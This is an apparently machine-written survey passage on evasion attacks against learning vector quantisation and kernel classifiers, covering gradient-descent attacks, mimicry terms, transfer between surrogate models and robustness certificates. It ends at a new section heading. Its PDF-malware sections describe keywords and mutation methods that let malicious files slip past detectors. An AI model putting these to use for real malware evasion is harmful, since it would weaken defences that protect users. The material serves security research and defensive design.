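# Evasion attacks on learning vector quantisation and kernel machines, and the secure design of prototype-based classifiers

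## Prototype classifiers, kernel machines and evasion attacks

A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to assign an input, such as an email, an image or a file, to one of a fixed set of classes. An evasion attack changes an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier mislabels it. The attack leaves the classifier unchanged, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker adds bad examples to the training data.

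Spammers practised evasion long before it became a research subject. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, give the example of a spammer who writes "che4p" because a filter reacts to the word "cheap". They trace the weakness to an assumption that most machine learning makes and an adversary deliberately breaks: that the inputs a classifier receives in use come from the same source as its training data.

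Most work on evasion since 2013 concerns deep neural networks. This section covers two simpler families that are also vulnerable: prototype classifiers, which label an input by its nearest stored example, and kernel machines, of which the support vector machine is the best known. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) cites successful attacks on nearest-neighbour methods, support vector machines and decision trees, and concludes that basically every kind of learning algorithm is vulnerable. Classifiers differ in how much an attacker must change the input, and in whether anyone can prove a minimum.

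### The smallest change that works

Write an input as a vector x of n numbers, its features. Let y be its correct label and c(x) the label that the classifier gives, and suppose that c(x) = y. The attacker adds a second vector δ, the perturbation. The usual definition, which Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, also adopt, looks for the smallest perturbation that works:

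minimise ‖δ‖ subject to c(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ X.

Here ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of δ, and X is the set of legal inputs. For an image with brightness from 0 to 1, a perturbation that pushes a pixel to 1.3 is not allowed. By convention, a point on the boundary between two classes counts as a success for the attacker, and an input the classifier already gets wrong has a smallest perturbation of zero.

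Many attacks fix a budget ε rather than seeking the smallest successful perturbation. They search among all perturbations with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for the one that maximises the classifier's loss, a number that grows as its output gets worse. If the smallest successful perturbation of an input is larger than ε, no attack within the budget can succeed on that input.

Four measures of size recur in this literature. Take an input with four features and the perturbation δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

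| Norm | What it measures | Value for δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of features changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 |

(Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves the count of changed features where it was. Theorems that hold for every norm therefore do not cover it.)

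The choice of norm matters in high dimensions. MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, contains greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, so each input has 784 features. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 produces a perturbation of size 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, but 2.8 in ℓ2, 78.4 in ℓ1 and 784 in ℓ0. Turning one pixel from black (0) to white (1) produces a perturbation of size 1 in all four. The first change is therefore ten times smaller than the second in ℓ∞ but 784 times larger in ℓ0. A claim that a classifier is robust means little unless the norm and the perturbation size are specified.

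### Labels from the nearest prototype

A nearest prototype classifier stores a set of prototypes, which are points in the input space, each with a fixed class label. It gives a new input the label of the closest prototype.

Most of what follows uses a two-dimensional example with a prototype of class A at (0, 0) and a prototype of class B at (4, 0). The input (0, 3) is at distance 3 from the first prototype and distance 5 from the second, so it gets label A. The points equally far from both prototypes form the vertical line on which the first coordinate is 2. The smallest perturbation that takes the input to this line is therefore δ = (2, 0), which has Euclidean length 2.

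With more prototypes, the same construction divides the space into Voronoi cells, one around each prototype, containing the points closer to it than to any other prototype. Under the Euclidean distance, the border between two neighbouring cells is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in higher dimensions). The region of a class is the union of its prototypes' cells. With many prototypes this region can have a complicated shape, but its border is still made up of flat pieces.

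The one-nearest-neighbour classifier is the extreme case in which every training example is a prototype. It needs no training but has to keep all the data. Classifying with a smaller, learned set of prototypes takes much less computation and, as Voráček and Hein note, typically gives better results on new inputs.

### From Kohonen's rule to GLVQ

Learning vector quantisation (LVQ) is the main family of methods for learning the prototypes from labelled data. The Finnish computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen introduced it in the late 1980s. His first rule, LVQ1, takes one training example at a time and finds the nearest prototype w. If the labels agree, w moves a small step towards the example; if they disagree, it moves a small step away:

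w ← w ± η(x − w),

where η is a small positive number, the learning rate. In the toy case, with η = 0.1 and a training example of class A at (0, 3), the A prototype moves from (0, 0) to (0, 0.3). Had the example belonged to class B, the A prototype would have retreated to (0, −0.3).

The rule is intuitive, but Kohonen did not derive it from a quantity to be minimised, and some later versions were unstable. When an example falls in a window around the border between two prototypes, LVQ2.1 moves both at once, pulling the one with the right label towards the example and pushing the one with the wrong label away. *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization* (Sato and Yamada, 1995) showed why LVQ2.1's prototypes drift apart indefinitely. Each step is proportional to the prototype's own distance from the example. The correct prototype is usually closer, so the push is usually stronger than the pull.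 In the toy case the pull is proportional to 3 and the push to 5.

Their remedy, generalised LVQ or GLVQ, starts from a cost function. For a training example x, let d⁺ be its distance to the closest prototype of the correct class and d⁻ its distance to the closest prototype of any other class. The loss term is

μ(x) = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻).

The numerator determines the sign of μ, which is negative when the correct prototype is closer, and the classifier is therefore right, and positive when the classifier is wrong. The denominator keeps μ between −1 and 1, however far the example is from the prototypes. Training adjusts the prototypes in small steps, by gradient descent, to lower the sum of φ(μ(x)) over all training examples, where φ is an increasing function. With an S-shaped φ, the examples near a class border have most of the influence on training.

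GLVQ normally uses squared Euclidean distances. For the input (0, 3), then, d⁺ = 9 and d⁻ = 25, and

μ = (9 − 25) / (9 + 25) = −16/34 ≈ −0.47.

The division also corrects the imbalance between the pull and the push. In GLVQ the pull on the correct prototype is proportional to d⁻ times that prototype's distance from the example, here 25 × 3 = 75, and the push on the wrong prototype is proportional to d⁺ times its distance, 9 × 5 = 45. The pull is now stronger than the push, and the prototypes converge. On printed Chinese characters in 500 classes, Sato and Yamada reported an error rate of 0.05 per cent, against 0.11 per cent for LVQ2.1.

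Because of the division, a GLVQ loss value indicates how clear-cut a decision is in relative terms and cannot be read as the size of a perturbation. If every distance in the toy case doubles, μ stays at −0.47, although the attacker must move the input twice as far.

Later variants keep this loss or a similar one but change the distance measure or the form of the prototypes. Generalised matrix LVQ (GMLVQ) learns a matrix Ω along with the prototypes and measures the distance between an input x and a prototype w as ‖Ωx − Ωw‖². Training gives more weight to features, or combinations of features, that help to tell the classes apart, and less to the rest. Generalised tangent LVQ (GTLVQ) replaces each point prototype with a flat subspace, such as a line or plane through the data, and measures the distance from the input to the nearest point of that subspace. A single prototype can then cover a range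 of variation within a class, such as one digit written at slightly different slants.

Robust soft LVQ (RSLVQ) computes class probabilities by modelling the data around each prototype as a Gaussian. For an input x, each prototype w contributes exp(−‖x − w‖²) to a total, and the probability of a class is the share of that total from its own prototypes. RSLVQ is not strictly a nearest prototype classifier, because several fairly close prototypes of one class can outweigh a single closer prototype of another.

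### Support vector machines and kernels

The support vector machine (SVM) comes from a different tradition. In its simplest form it separates two classes, which it labels +1 and −1, with a linear score

f(x) = v·x + b,

where v is a vector of learned weights, one for each feature, and b is a learned constant. A positive score means class +1 and a negative score class −1. The boundary, where the score is zero, is a hyperplane. Many hyperplanes may separate the same training data. The SVM picks the one whose distance to the nearest training example is greatest, and that distance is its margin.

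Real data seldom separate cleanly, so the common "soft-margin" version lets some examples fall inside the margin or on the wrong side, at a price. It minimises

½‖v‖² + C Σ ξᵢ,

where ξᵢ measures how badly example i violates the margin. Shrinking v widens the margin, and the constant C sets how heavily violations weigh against width.

The form of the solution makes the SVM similar to prototype methods. Biggio and colleagues give the optimal weight vector as a sum over training examples, v = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ and αᵢ lies between 0 and C. Examples safely beyond the margin have αᵢ = 0 and drop out of the sum. The rest, which lie on the margin or violate it, are usually called support vectors. Substituting the sum into the score gives f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b, which depends on the data only through inner products between pairs of points.

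Those products can give way to another measure of similarity, a kernel k:

f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b.

A valid kernel equals the ordinary product of the two points after some transformation into a different and often much larger space. The SVM thus remains linear in that space while its boundary in the original space can curve, and nobody has to compute the transformation. A kernel machine, in general, is a classifier whose score has this form. The most common choice for k is the Gaussian kernel, also known as the radial basis function or RBF kernel:

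k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²).

The kernel equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster for larger γ. Far from all support vectors, every term of the sum is close to zero, so the label depends almost entirely on the sign of b.

Suppose the two prototypes in the toy case are support vectors instead, A with label +1 and B with label −1. Let each have weight 1, with b = 0 and γ = 0.1. The score of the input (0, 3) is exp(−0.9) − exp(−2.5) ≈ 0.41 − 0.08 = 0.33, which is positive, so the input again gets A's label. The score is positive exactly where A is the closer point, so this kernel machine and the nearest prototype classifier have the same boundary.

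### Stored points and readable decisions

Prototype classifiers and kernel machines both label an input by comparing it with stored points. A nearest prototype classifier uses only the closest point, whereas a kernel machine adds up weighted similarities to all of them. RSLVQ lies in between, since with two classes its decision amounts to that of a Gaussian kernel machine with equal weights and learned centres. There are also hybrids, such as kernel GLVQ, which runs GLVQ in the space that a kernel defines.

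Support vectors come from the edge of a class, but LVQ prototypes usually lie in its interior. *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Nova and Estévez, 2015) emphasises this difference, describing prototypes as typical and support vectors as extreme. The designer of an LVQ model also fixes the number of prototypes in advance, whereas the number of support vectors tends to grow with the training set.

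Prototype classifiers have a reputation for interpretability because a user can look at the prototype that decided a case, as an image if the inputs are images, and judge whether the resemblance makes sense. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, write that this has made such models a preferred choice in medicine, where clinical trials require interpretable models. Kernel machines are harder to interpret. Each support vector is a real training example that contributes an explicit amount to the score, but a decision may depend on a great many of them at once. Nova and Estévez class SVMs as black boxes. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, likewise describe their GLVQ classifier as interpretable and the linear SVM they compare it with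 as not interpretable.

Villmann, Bohnsack and Kaden (2017) point out in *Can Learning Vector Quantization Be an Alternative to SVM and Deep Learning?* that nothing in the GLVQ cost function forces prototypes to be typical of their class. Two prototypes can move away from the border between them by the same amount without changing the classification. The MNIST prototypes that Saralajew and colleagues trained in 2019 could even leave the valid range of pixel values, in which case they would no longer correspond to any image. Keeping them within that range would have reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

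### Surviving attacks and having a certificate

A claim that a classifier resists evasion can be supported by testing it with attacks or by proof. In a test, the tester runs one or more attacks on every test input, with perturbations up to some size ε in some norm. The empirical robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the classifier's label for a given input, whatever method the attacker uses. The certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at size ε.

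A successful attack gives an upper bound on the length of the smallest successful perturbation, and a certificate gives a lower bound. In the toy case, the smallest successful perturbation of (0, 3) has length 2. A weak attack might instead find the perturbation (2.5, 0.5), which has length about 2.55, and from this alone a tester could conclude only that the minimum is 2.55 or less. A conservative proof might establish that no perturbation shorter than 1 can succeed. For prototype classifiers, half the gap between the two distances, which the literature calls the hypothesis margin, gives exactly this lower bound.

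The same holds for a whole test set. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and, of those 90, the attacks tried break 30 and certificates exist for 45. The empirical robust accuracy is 60 per cent, the certified robust accuracy is 45 per cent, and the true robust accuracy lies between the two, inclusive. This range can narrow if a better attack lowers the empirical figure or a sharper proof raises the certified one.

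Empirical estimates of robustness have often proved too high. Khan and colleagues cite defensive distillation, a way of training neural networks that its proponents said cut the success rate of attacks to 0.5 per cent. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published an attack that succeeded against it every time. Khan and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein retested 49 published defences using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one defence, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight.

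A low empirical accuracy shows that a model can be evaded on many inputs, because the attacks succeeded, but a high one may reflect either a strong model or a weak attack. A high certified accuracy is proof of robustness, while a low one may result from a fragile model or a loose proof. If one model's certified accuracy exceeds another's empirical accuracy on the same data, for the same norm and perturbation size, the first model is more robust on that test. A high empirical accuracy for one model and a modest certified accuracy for another do not show which is harder to evade.

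Each certificate covers only a single input, for perturbations in the stated norm and up to the stated size. Some methods compute the smallest perturbation exactly, but this is feasible only for very small neural networks. Others give guarantees that hold only with high probability. Much of the interest in prototype classifiers comes from the flat borders between their cells, which make distances to the boundary far easier to calculate.

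### A reputation older than the tests

LVQ had a reputation for robustness well before anyone attacked it systematically. The 2017 review by Villmann and colleagues describes prototype methods as "known to be robust" and attributes LVQ's popularity partly to its robust behaviour. Two years later, Saralajew and colleagues observed that people often claimed that LVQ was among the most robust approaches to classification, but that nobody had actively studied whether it was.

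Part of the explanation is probably that the meaning of "robust" has shifted. RSLVQ has had the word in its name since 2003, a decade before the work that drew wide attention to attacks on neural networks. Villmann and colleagues praise it for frequently giving very stable solutions, but this stability concerns the outcome of training, not an adversary who changes the inputs afterwards.

A better argument for robustness was geometric. LVQ divides the space into cells around its prototypes, so an input well inside a cell must move some distance before its label changes. Another argument came from margin theory. In 2002 Koby Crammer and colleagues showed that LVQ-type learning maximises the hypothesis margin, and they used that margin to bound the error on new data. GLVQ also tends to maximise this margin, and it measures distances in the input space, where the attacker makes changes. Saralajew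 and colleagues therefore thought that theory gave reason to expect GLVQ to be robust.

Crammer's bounds, however, concern generalisation, meaning accuracy on fresh inputs from the same source as the training data. An attacker can choose inputs that this source would hardly ever produce. Saralajew and colleagues insist that neither generalisation nor robustness to attack implies the other, and that a model has to learn each explicitly. The theoretical argument is also weaker for variants that change the distance. GMLVQ enlarges its margin in the space that the matrix Ω produces. If Ω stretches some direction strongly, an attacker's small step in the input space becomes a large one in that space.

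## What attackers can do, and how they evade kernel machines

Kernel machines also once had a reputation for robustness, based on a test. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov published a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. Against a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, their most aggressive strategy worked for only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files. They had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the kernel's nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert. Biggio and Roli (2017) reject that hypothesis in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning. They argue that the strategy suited linear classifiers, so its failure against a nonlinear one does not show how that model would fare against an attack designed for it.

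*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes an attack that follows the derivative of the classifier's score. The method applies to any classifier with a differentiable score.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

Biggio and colleagues begin by asking what the attacker wants, knows and can change. This scheme comes from *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), which Biggio and Roli wrote with Giorgio Fumera in 2013. The 2014 chapter on support vector machines explains in more detail how it applies to evasion. The US standards agency NIST (2025) still classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

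Malicious inputs are labelled +1 and legitimate ones −1, so the attacker needs a negative score. Biggio and colleagues assume that she wants the lowest score she can reach within a fixed limit on her changes, because a defender could catch an input that scores just below zero by shifting the decision threshold a little. This budget version of the problem usually produces larger perturbations than a search for the smallest one that works.

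Biggio and Roli argue that the main misconception about evasion is that attacks should change the input as little as possible. The smallest perturbation that succeeds measures how sensitive a classifier is, but an attacker who can change the input more will do so. They recommend plotting a classifier's error as the allowed perturbation grows, which they call a security evaluation curve. The ranking of two classifiers can change as the perturbation grows, and the one that is more accurate on unmodified data may fail first.

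The 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues lists five things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and feedback from the deployed classifier, meaning the labels it returns. Two combinations matter here. With full knowledge, the attacker knows the features and the trained model, so she can compute the score of any input. With limited knowledge, she knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. She collects data from a similar source, trains a surrogate classifier on them and attacks the surrogate, hoping that the result also fools the target. If she can submit inputs to the target, she labels her data with the labels it returns, so that the surrogate also learns the target's mistakes.

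Attackers almost always know something about the system they target. Biggio and Roli point out that even someone who can only send queries to an animal classifier knows that its makers trained it on pictures of animals and that its features are pixels.

The attacker's capability covers which data she can alter and how. Biggio and colleagues assume that she can modify every malicious input but no legitimate ones, and that she cannot change the proportion of inputs that are malicious. The application determines which features she can change, in which direction and by how much.

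### Images that must look the same, files that must still work

For images, researchers usually use a norm to limit how much an attacker can change the input. The attacker may lighten or darken any pixel independently of the others, as long as the whole perturbation stays within the limit. The limit roughly approximates the requirement that a person should still see the same picture.

Nobody looks at the internal structure of a PDF file, so the main constraint on modifying a malicious one is that it must still deliver its attack. A PDF consists of linked objects, such as pages, scripts and embedded programs, which are identified by keywords. Deleting an object can easily corrupt the file, but adding one is simple because the format allows anyone to append a new version of the document to the old one. In the experiments of Biggio and colleagues, each feature is the number of times a keyword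 occurs, and the attacker may only increase these counts. The ℓ1 norm of the perturbation is then the number of keywords she adds. Additions also make the file bigger, so it takes longer to transmit and infects fewer machines.

The kinds of change an attacker is allowed to make can decide whether an attack succeeds, as a small spam filter shows. Suppose a linear filter gives the word "cheap" a weight of 2, "pills" 1.5, "meeting" −1.8 and "regards" −0.6, with a constant b of −1, and marks an email as spam if its score is positive. An email that contains only the first two words scores 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, so it is marked as spam. For a linear filter with a limit on the number of changed words, *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* gives the best possible attack, which is to go through the words from the largest absolute weight down, disguising those that count towards spam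 and inserting those that count against it. With two changes, the attacker disguises "cheap" and inserts "meeting", which lowers the score to −1.3 and gets the email through. If she could only add words, her two changes would be to insert "meeting" and "regards", and the email would score 0.1 and still be marked as spam.

### Following the score downhill

An attacker can tell from a linear classifier's weights which features to change. The attack of Biggio and colleagues extends this to curved boundaries by using the gradient, the vector of the score's derivatives with respect to each feature. The score rises fastest in the direction of the gradient, so the attacker moves the opposite way.

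In a kernel machine's score f(x), only the kernel values depend on x, so the gradient is Σ αᵢyᵢ∇k(x, xᵢ). For the RBF kernel, the chain rule gives

∇k(x, xᵢ) = −2γ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ),

and therefore

∇f(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ).

A step against this gradient moves the input away from the malicious support vectors and towards the legitimate ones. Each support vector influences the step in proportion to its weight αᵢ, its kernel value and its distance from the input. This resembles the pull and push of LVQ training, except that the input moves and the stored points stay fixed. With a linear kernel, the gradient is the weight vector v everywhere.

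The attacker minimises an objective E(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max, where x⁰ is the original malicious input, d is a distance suited to the application and d_max is the maximum distance allowed. In the simplest version, E(x) is the target classifier's score, or the surrogate's score if she does not know the target's.

1. Start at x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient of E at the current point and scale it to length 1.
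3. Move a fixed small distance t in the opposite direction.
4. If the new point is outside the allowed region, project it back onto the region's edge. Under a Euclidean limit this means shortening the perturbation to length d_max. Pixel values must also return to the range from 0 to 1, and keyword counts may not fall below their original values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until E hardly changes from one round to the next.

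The published pseudocode for step 5 contains a slip. It stops the attack when the new value of E minus the old one is less than a small positive constant. Any step that lowers E makes this difference negative, so the attack would end after the first such step. The rule has to use the size of the change, and Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) later wrote it with an absolute value in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*

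Features such as keyword counts need a different step because they can only change by whole numbers. The attacker changes the single feature with the largest derivative, provided that the change is allowed. The 2014 chapter warns that a whole unit may be too large a step and raise the objective, so the attacker should skip any feature for which that happens.

### Where descent stalls

Gradient descent on the score does not always take an input across the boundary. An example is the earlier kernel machine with two equally weighted support vectors, here a malicious one, A, at (0, 0) and a legitimate one, B, at (4, 0). The attack starts from a malicious input at (0, 3), two units from the boundary. If γ is 1 instead of 0.1, the input's kernel value is e⁻⁹ ≈ 0.0001 for A and e⁻²⁵ for B, which is almost nine million times smaller. The gradient therefore depends almost entirely on A, and descent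 moves the input straight up, away from A and parallel to the boundary. At (0, 4) the score is about 0.0000001. It keeps shrinking but never becomes negative, and the attack fails because the changes soon fall below the stopping threshold.

Biggio and colleagues identify the general cause. The attack can drift into regions with almost no training data, where training does little to shape the score. The surface there may be flat on the malicious side of the boundary, as in this example. An attacker's surrogate also approximates the target poorly in such regions, so even a point that the surrogate labels as legitimate may not fool the real classifier.

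Their remedy is to reward the attacker for staying close to known legitimate inputs:

E(x) = f(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n inputs that the classifier labels as legitimate. It estimates how densely such inputs lie around x. The parameter h sets how far each input's influence reaches, and λ sets how much weight density gets relative to the score. They call this added term mimicry, after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal traffic.

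In the two-point example, suppose the attacker knows one legitimate input, at B, and sets λ = 1 and h = 10, with squared Euclidean distance in the exponent. At (0, 3) the pull towards B is now over a hundred times stronger than the push from A. The input moves almost straight towards B and crosses the boundary near (2, 1.5), after about 2.5 units, compared with 2 units by the shortest route.

The density term causes that detour, which can make an attack fail on a tight budget when it would otherwise have succeeded. The term can also steer an attack away from an empty region where the score happens to be negative and evasion would have been easy. The density term helps most when the gradient of the score is close to zero, which for an RBF machine depends largely on the width of the kernel.

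### Digits and PDF files

In the first demonstration, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM with C = 1 on 100 MNIST images to tell threes from sevens, and gave the attacker full knowledge. The attacker could change an image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total on the 0–255 scale. With pixels scaled to 0–1, this is an ℓ1 distance of about 19.6, equivalent to turning about twenty of the 784 pixels from black to white. Without the density term, the classifier soon labelled the three a seven, although the image barely resembled one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a blend of the two digits. The demonstration used a single image, so it gives no evasion rate.

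The PDF experiment used 500 malicious files from a public collection called Contagio and 500 harmless ones from the web. The researchers made five random splits of these files, each with 500 for training and 500 for testing. Each split yielded about 100 keyword features, with counts capped at 100. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but could not remove any. The researchers set each classifier's threshold to wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of harmless files, then measured the share of malicious files the classifier missed.

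Under limited knowledge, the attacker had 100 files, a fifth of the number in the target's training set, and labelled them with the target's own classifications. Using the true labels gave similar results, because the targets classified nearly all of these files correctly.

| Target | Full knowledge, no density term | Effect of the density term (λ = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Evaded almost always, with 5 to 10 added keywords | Lower success, because the path is less direct |
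| RBF SVM | Error rises in a similar way, but more slowly | Much higher success at γ = 1 under full knowledge |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | Seemingly much more robust | Much higher success under full and limited knowledge |

The linear SVM's gradient is constant, so the attack evaded it by adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized, until the count reached its cap, and then moving on to the next. Changing the regularisation constant C made no difference. The attack also often added /OpenAction, /Comment, /Root and /PageLayout, which all occur mainly in harmless files. An attacker can add these keywords by inserting comments, harmless actions or extra pages.

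The neural network's apparent strength was mostly an artefact of the first attack. Its score is nearly flat away from the boundary, so plain gradient descent could not get started on many files. Once the density term gave the attack a direction, the network was much easier to evade. Anyone who read only the first column of the table would have ranked the three models wrongly, or at least with far too much confidence. Šrndić and Laskov had been misled about their detector for the same reason.

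Without the density term, attacks with limited knowledge succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge. According to the 2014 chapter, adding the density term brought no significant gain against the RBF SVM when the attacker worked from a surrogate.

These datasets are small, and a detector that only counts keywords is easy to evade. The experiment shows that an RBF kernel provides no protection by itself. The RBF machine withstood this attack longer than the linear one, but a better attack could change that.

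### Attackers who also delete

Later attackers no longer limited themselves to adding content to a PDF. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, describes a method by Xu and colleagues that both injects and deletes content. The EvadeML tool is based on this method, and *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) uses it as its main attack. EvadeML needs only the target's scores, not its gradient. It makes randomly altered copies of a malicious file by inserting, deleting and swapping objects. It then runs each copy in a sandbox to check that it is still malicious, gets its score from the target, and breeds the next generation from the most promising copies.

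EvadeML was effective against the detectors PDFrate, which uses decision trees, and SL2013, which Šrndić and Laskov published in 2013. The 0.025 per cent figure applied to only one strategy.

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) presents a stronger version of this attack. The attack evaded four detectors, including some trained to resist evasion, with a working variant of every malicious file it started from. This took between three days and two weeks per detector. It did not work on a monotonic classifier, whose score cannot fall when a file gains content. Designers can therefore still block evasion that relies on adding content, even though attackers are no longer limited to it.

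### Why an attack on one model works on another

According to Biggio and Roli, the surrogate's success in 2013 was the first experimental evidence that evasion attacks transfer between models, at least those of the same type. Demontis and colleagues explained why attacks transfer. Let ℓ be the target's loss on a correctly labelled input, and suppose the attacker may use a perturbation δ of Euclidean length at most ε. For small perturbations, the loss rises by roughly δ·∇ℓ, the inner product of the perturbation and the loss gradient.

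An attacker who knows only a surrogate, with loss ℓ̂, chooses the direction that looks best there:

δ = ε ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖.

Substituting this into the target's loss gives an increase of about

ε ‖∇ℓ‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With full knowledge the angle is zero and the increase is ε‖∇ℓ‖. A surrogate whose gradient is 60 degrees off achieves half of that, and one at right angles achieves nothing.

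The formula contains two of the causes of transfer. The length of the target's gradient measures how vulnerable the target is, whatever surrogate the attacker uses, and the cosine measures how well a particular surrogate stands in for the target. Demontis and colleagues add a third cause, which is how much the surrogate's loss would change if the attacker had trained it on a different sample of the same data. The straight-line approximation leaves this out. A complicated model's loss surface has many dips that are specific to its training set, and an attack that ends in one of them may not transfer because the target may have no similar dip.

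Their experiments covered linear and RBF SVMs, logistic and ridge classifiers, neural networks and random forests, each in a simpler and a more complex version. On the MNIST digits 8 and 9, they trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, without querying the target. They tested with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 5 and repeated everything ten times.

Attacks built on simpler (more strongly regularised) surrogates transferred better on average, with a statistically significant advantage for each learning algorithm. They remained nearly as effective when the attacker had only a fifth of the surrogate data, or 1,180 images. The angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients was a good predictor of how much of the full-knowledge damage an attack could do. An attacker can't measure that angle without access to the target, so the practical advice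 is to choose a smooth surrogate, though its gradients may not align well with the target's.

A second test used Drebin, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. The attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but could not remove any. The main findings held except for random forests, which were much more robust than they had been on the digits. The difference again depended on the kind of change allowed. On the digits, even small perturbations could evade the forests easily. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Such an attack alters almost every pixel, so it is likely to affect most trees at once. On Drebin, the attack could alter only a few features, which left most trees unaffected.

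Decision trees have no useful gradient, so a surrogate model is valuable even to an attacker with full knowledge. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* describes how Šrndić and Laskov attacked the tree-based PDFrate by using a differentiable SVM in its place.

### What newer transfer studies add

Definitions of a transfer attacker have become stricter since 2013. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) both give the attacker full access to her surrogate but no queries to the target, whereas the limited-knowledge attacker of 2013 labelled her files by querying the target. Demontis and colleagues' attackers already met the stricter standard. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) still uses their explanation, which links transfer to a perturbation's alignment with the model's weights and to the model's complexity.

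Their advice on choosing a surrogate needs qualifying, at least for deep networks. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine transfer attacks on image classifiers, using 181 models. Some of the models were "defended", usually by being trained to withstand perturbations. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The defended surrogate in the table has middling robustness.

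| Surrogate | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| Defended | 20.9 | 9.0 |

An attacker does best when her surrogate matches the target. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they were. Against defended models, the best attack with a defended surrogate reduced accuracy by 17.2 points, compared with 4.6 for the best attack with an undefended one. It made little difference how robust the defended surrogate was. Gradient alignment is a plausible explanation, since two models trained to resist perturbations are probably sensitive to the same features. On this evidence, a smooth surrogate is a sensible default when the attacker knows nothing about the target, but a matching one is better when she knows enough to choose it.

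### Published prototypes and the attacker's knowledge

The same three questions apply to prototype classifiers, and the answers about the attacker's goal and capability barely change. She still wants the classifier to make a confident mistake, which in GLVQ she can measure with the loss term μ. Her capability depends on the data, so the same rules about adding and deleting objects would apply whether a malware detector was built from prototypes or support vectors.

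Attackers can learn about these models from the same prototypes that make them interpretable. A hospital or company that publishes its labelled prototypes to explain its decisions also reveals the trained model if the model uses ordinary Euclidean distance. For GMLVQ, an attacker would also need the learned matrix Ω. If users see only the prototype that decided their own case, an attacker can collect the full set over a number of queries. Someone who knows that the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (4, 0) can work out the boundary by hand, without training a surrogate.

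How much this harms the defender depends on how much secrecy protected the model in the first place. In the PDF experiment, the attacker lost little by not knowing the target, as long as she could gather 100 similar files. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate the effect of a much smaller disclosure, whether a model is defended. They compared a defender who reveals this with one who keeps it secret and can vary the choice. Revealing it helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. Those gains are small, but the attacker learned only a single yes or no. Neither study included LVQ models, for which the gap between full and limited knowledge could be larger or smaller.

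Biggio and colleagues argue against relying on secrets that may not last, and recommend assuming that the attacker knows at least the features and the learning algorithm. That assumption is too weak for a classifier with public prototypes, which can be tested realistically only against an attacker who knows everything about the model.

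## Designing kernel machines that are harder to evade

If the attacker knows the whole model, a designer can protect it only by placing the boundary far from the inputs. For a linear SVM, this distance has an exact formula, and training can take it into account. Curved boundaries have no such formula, and some settings that seem to protect a kernel machine defeat only one kind of attack.

### Penalising the right norm of the weights

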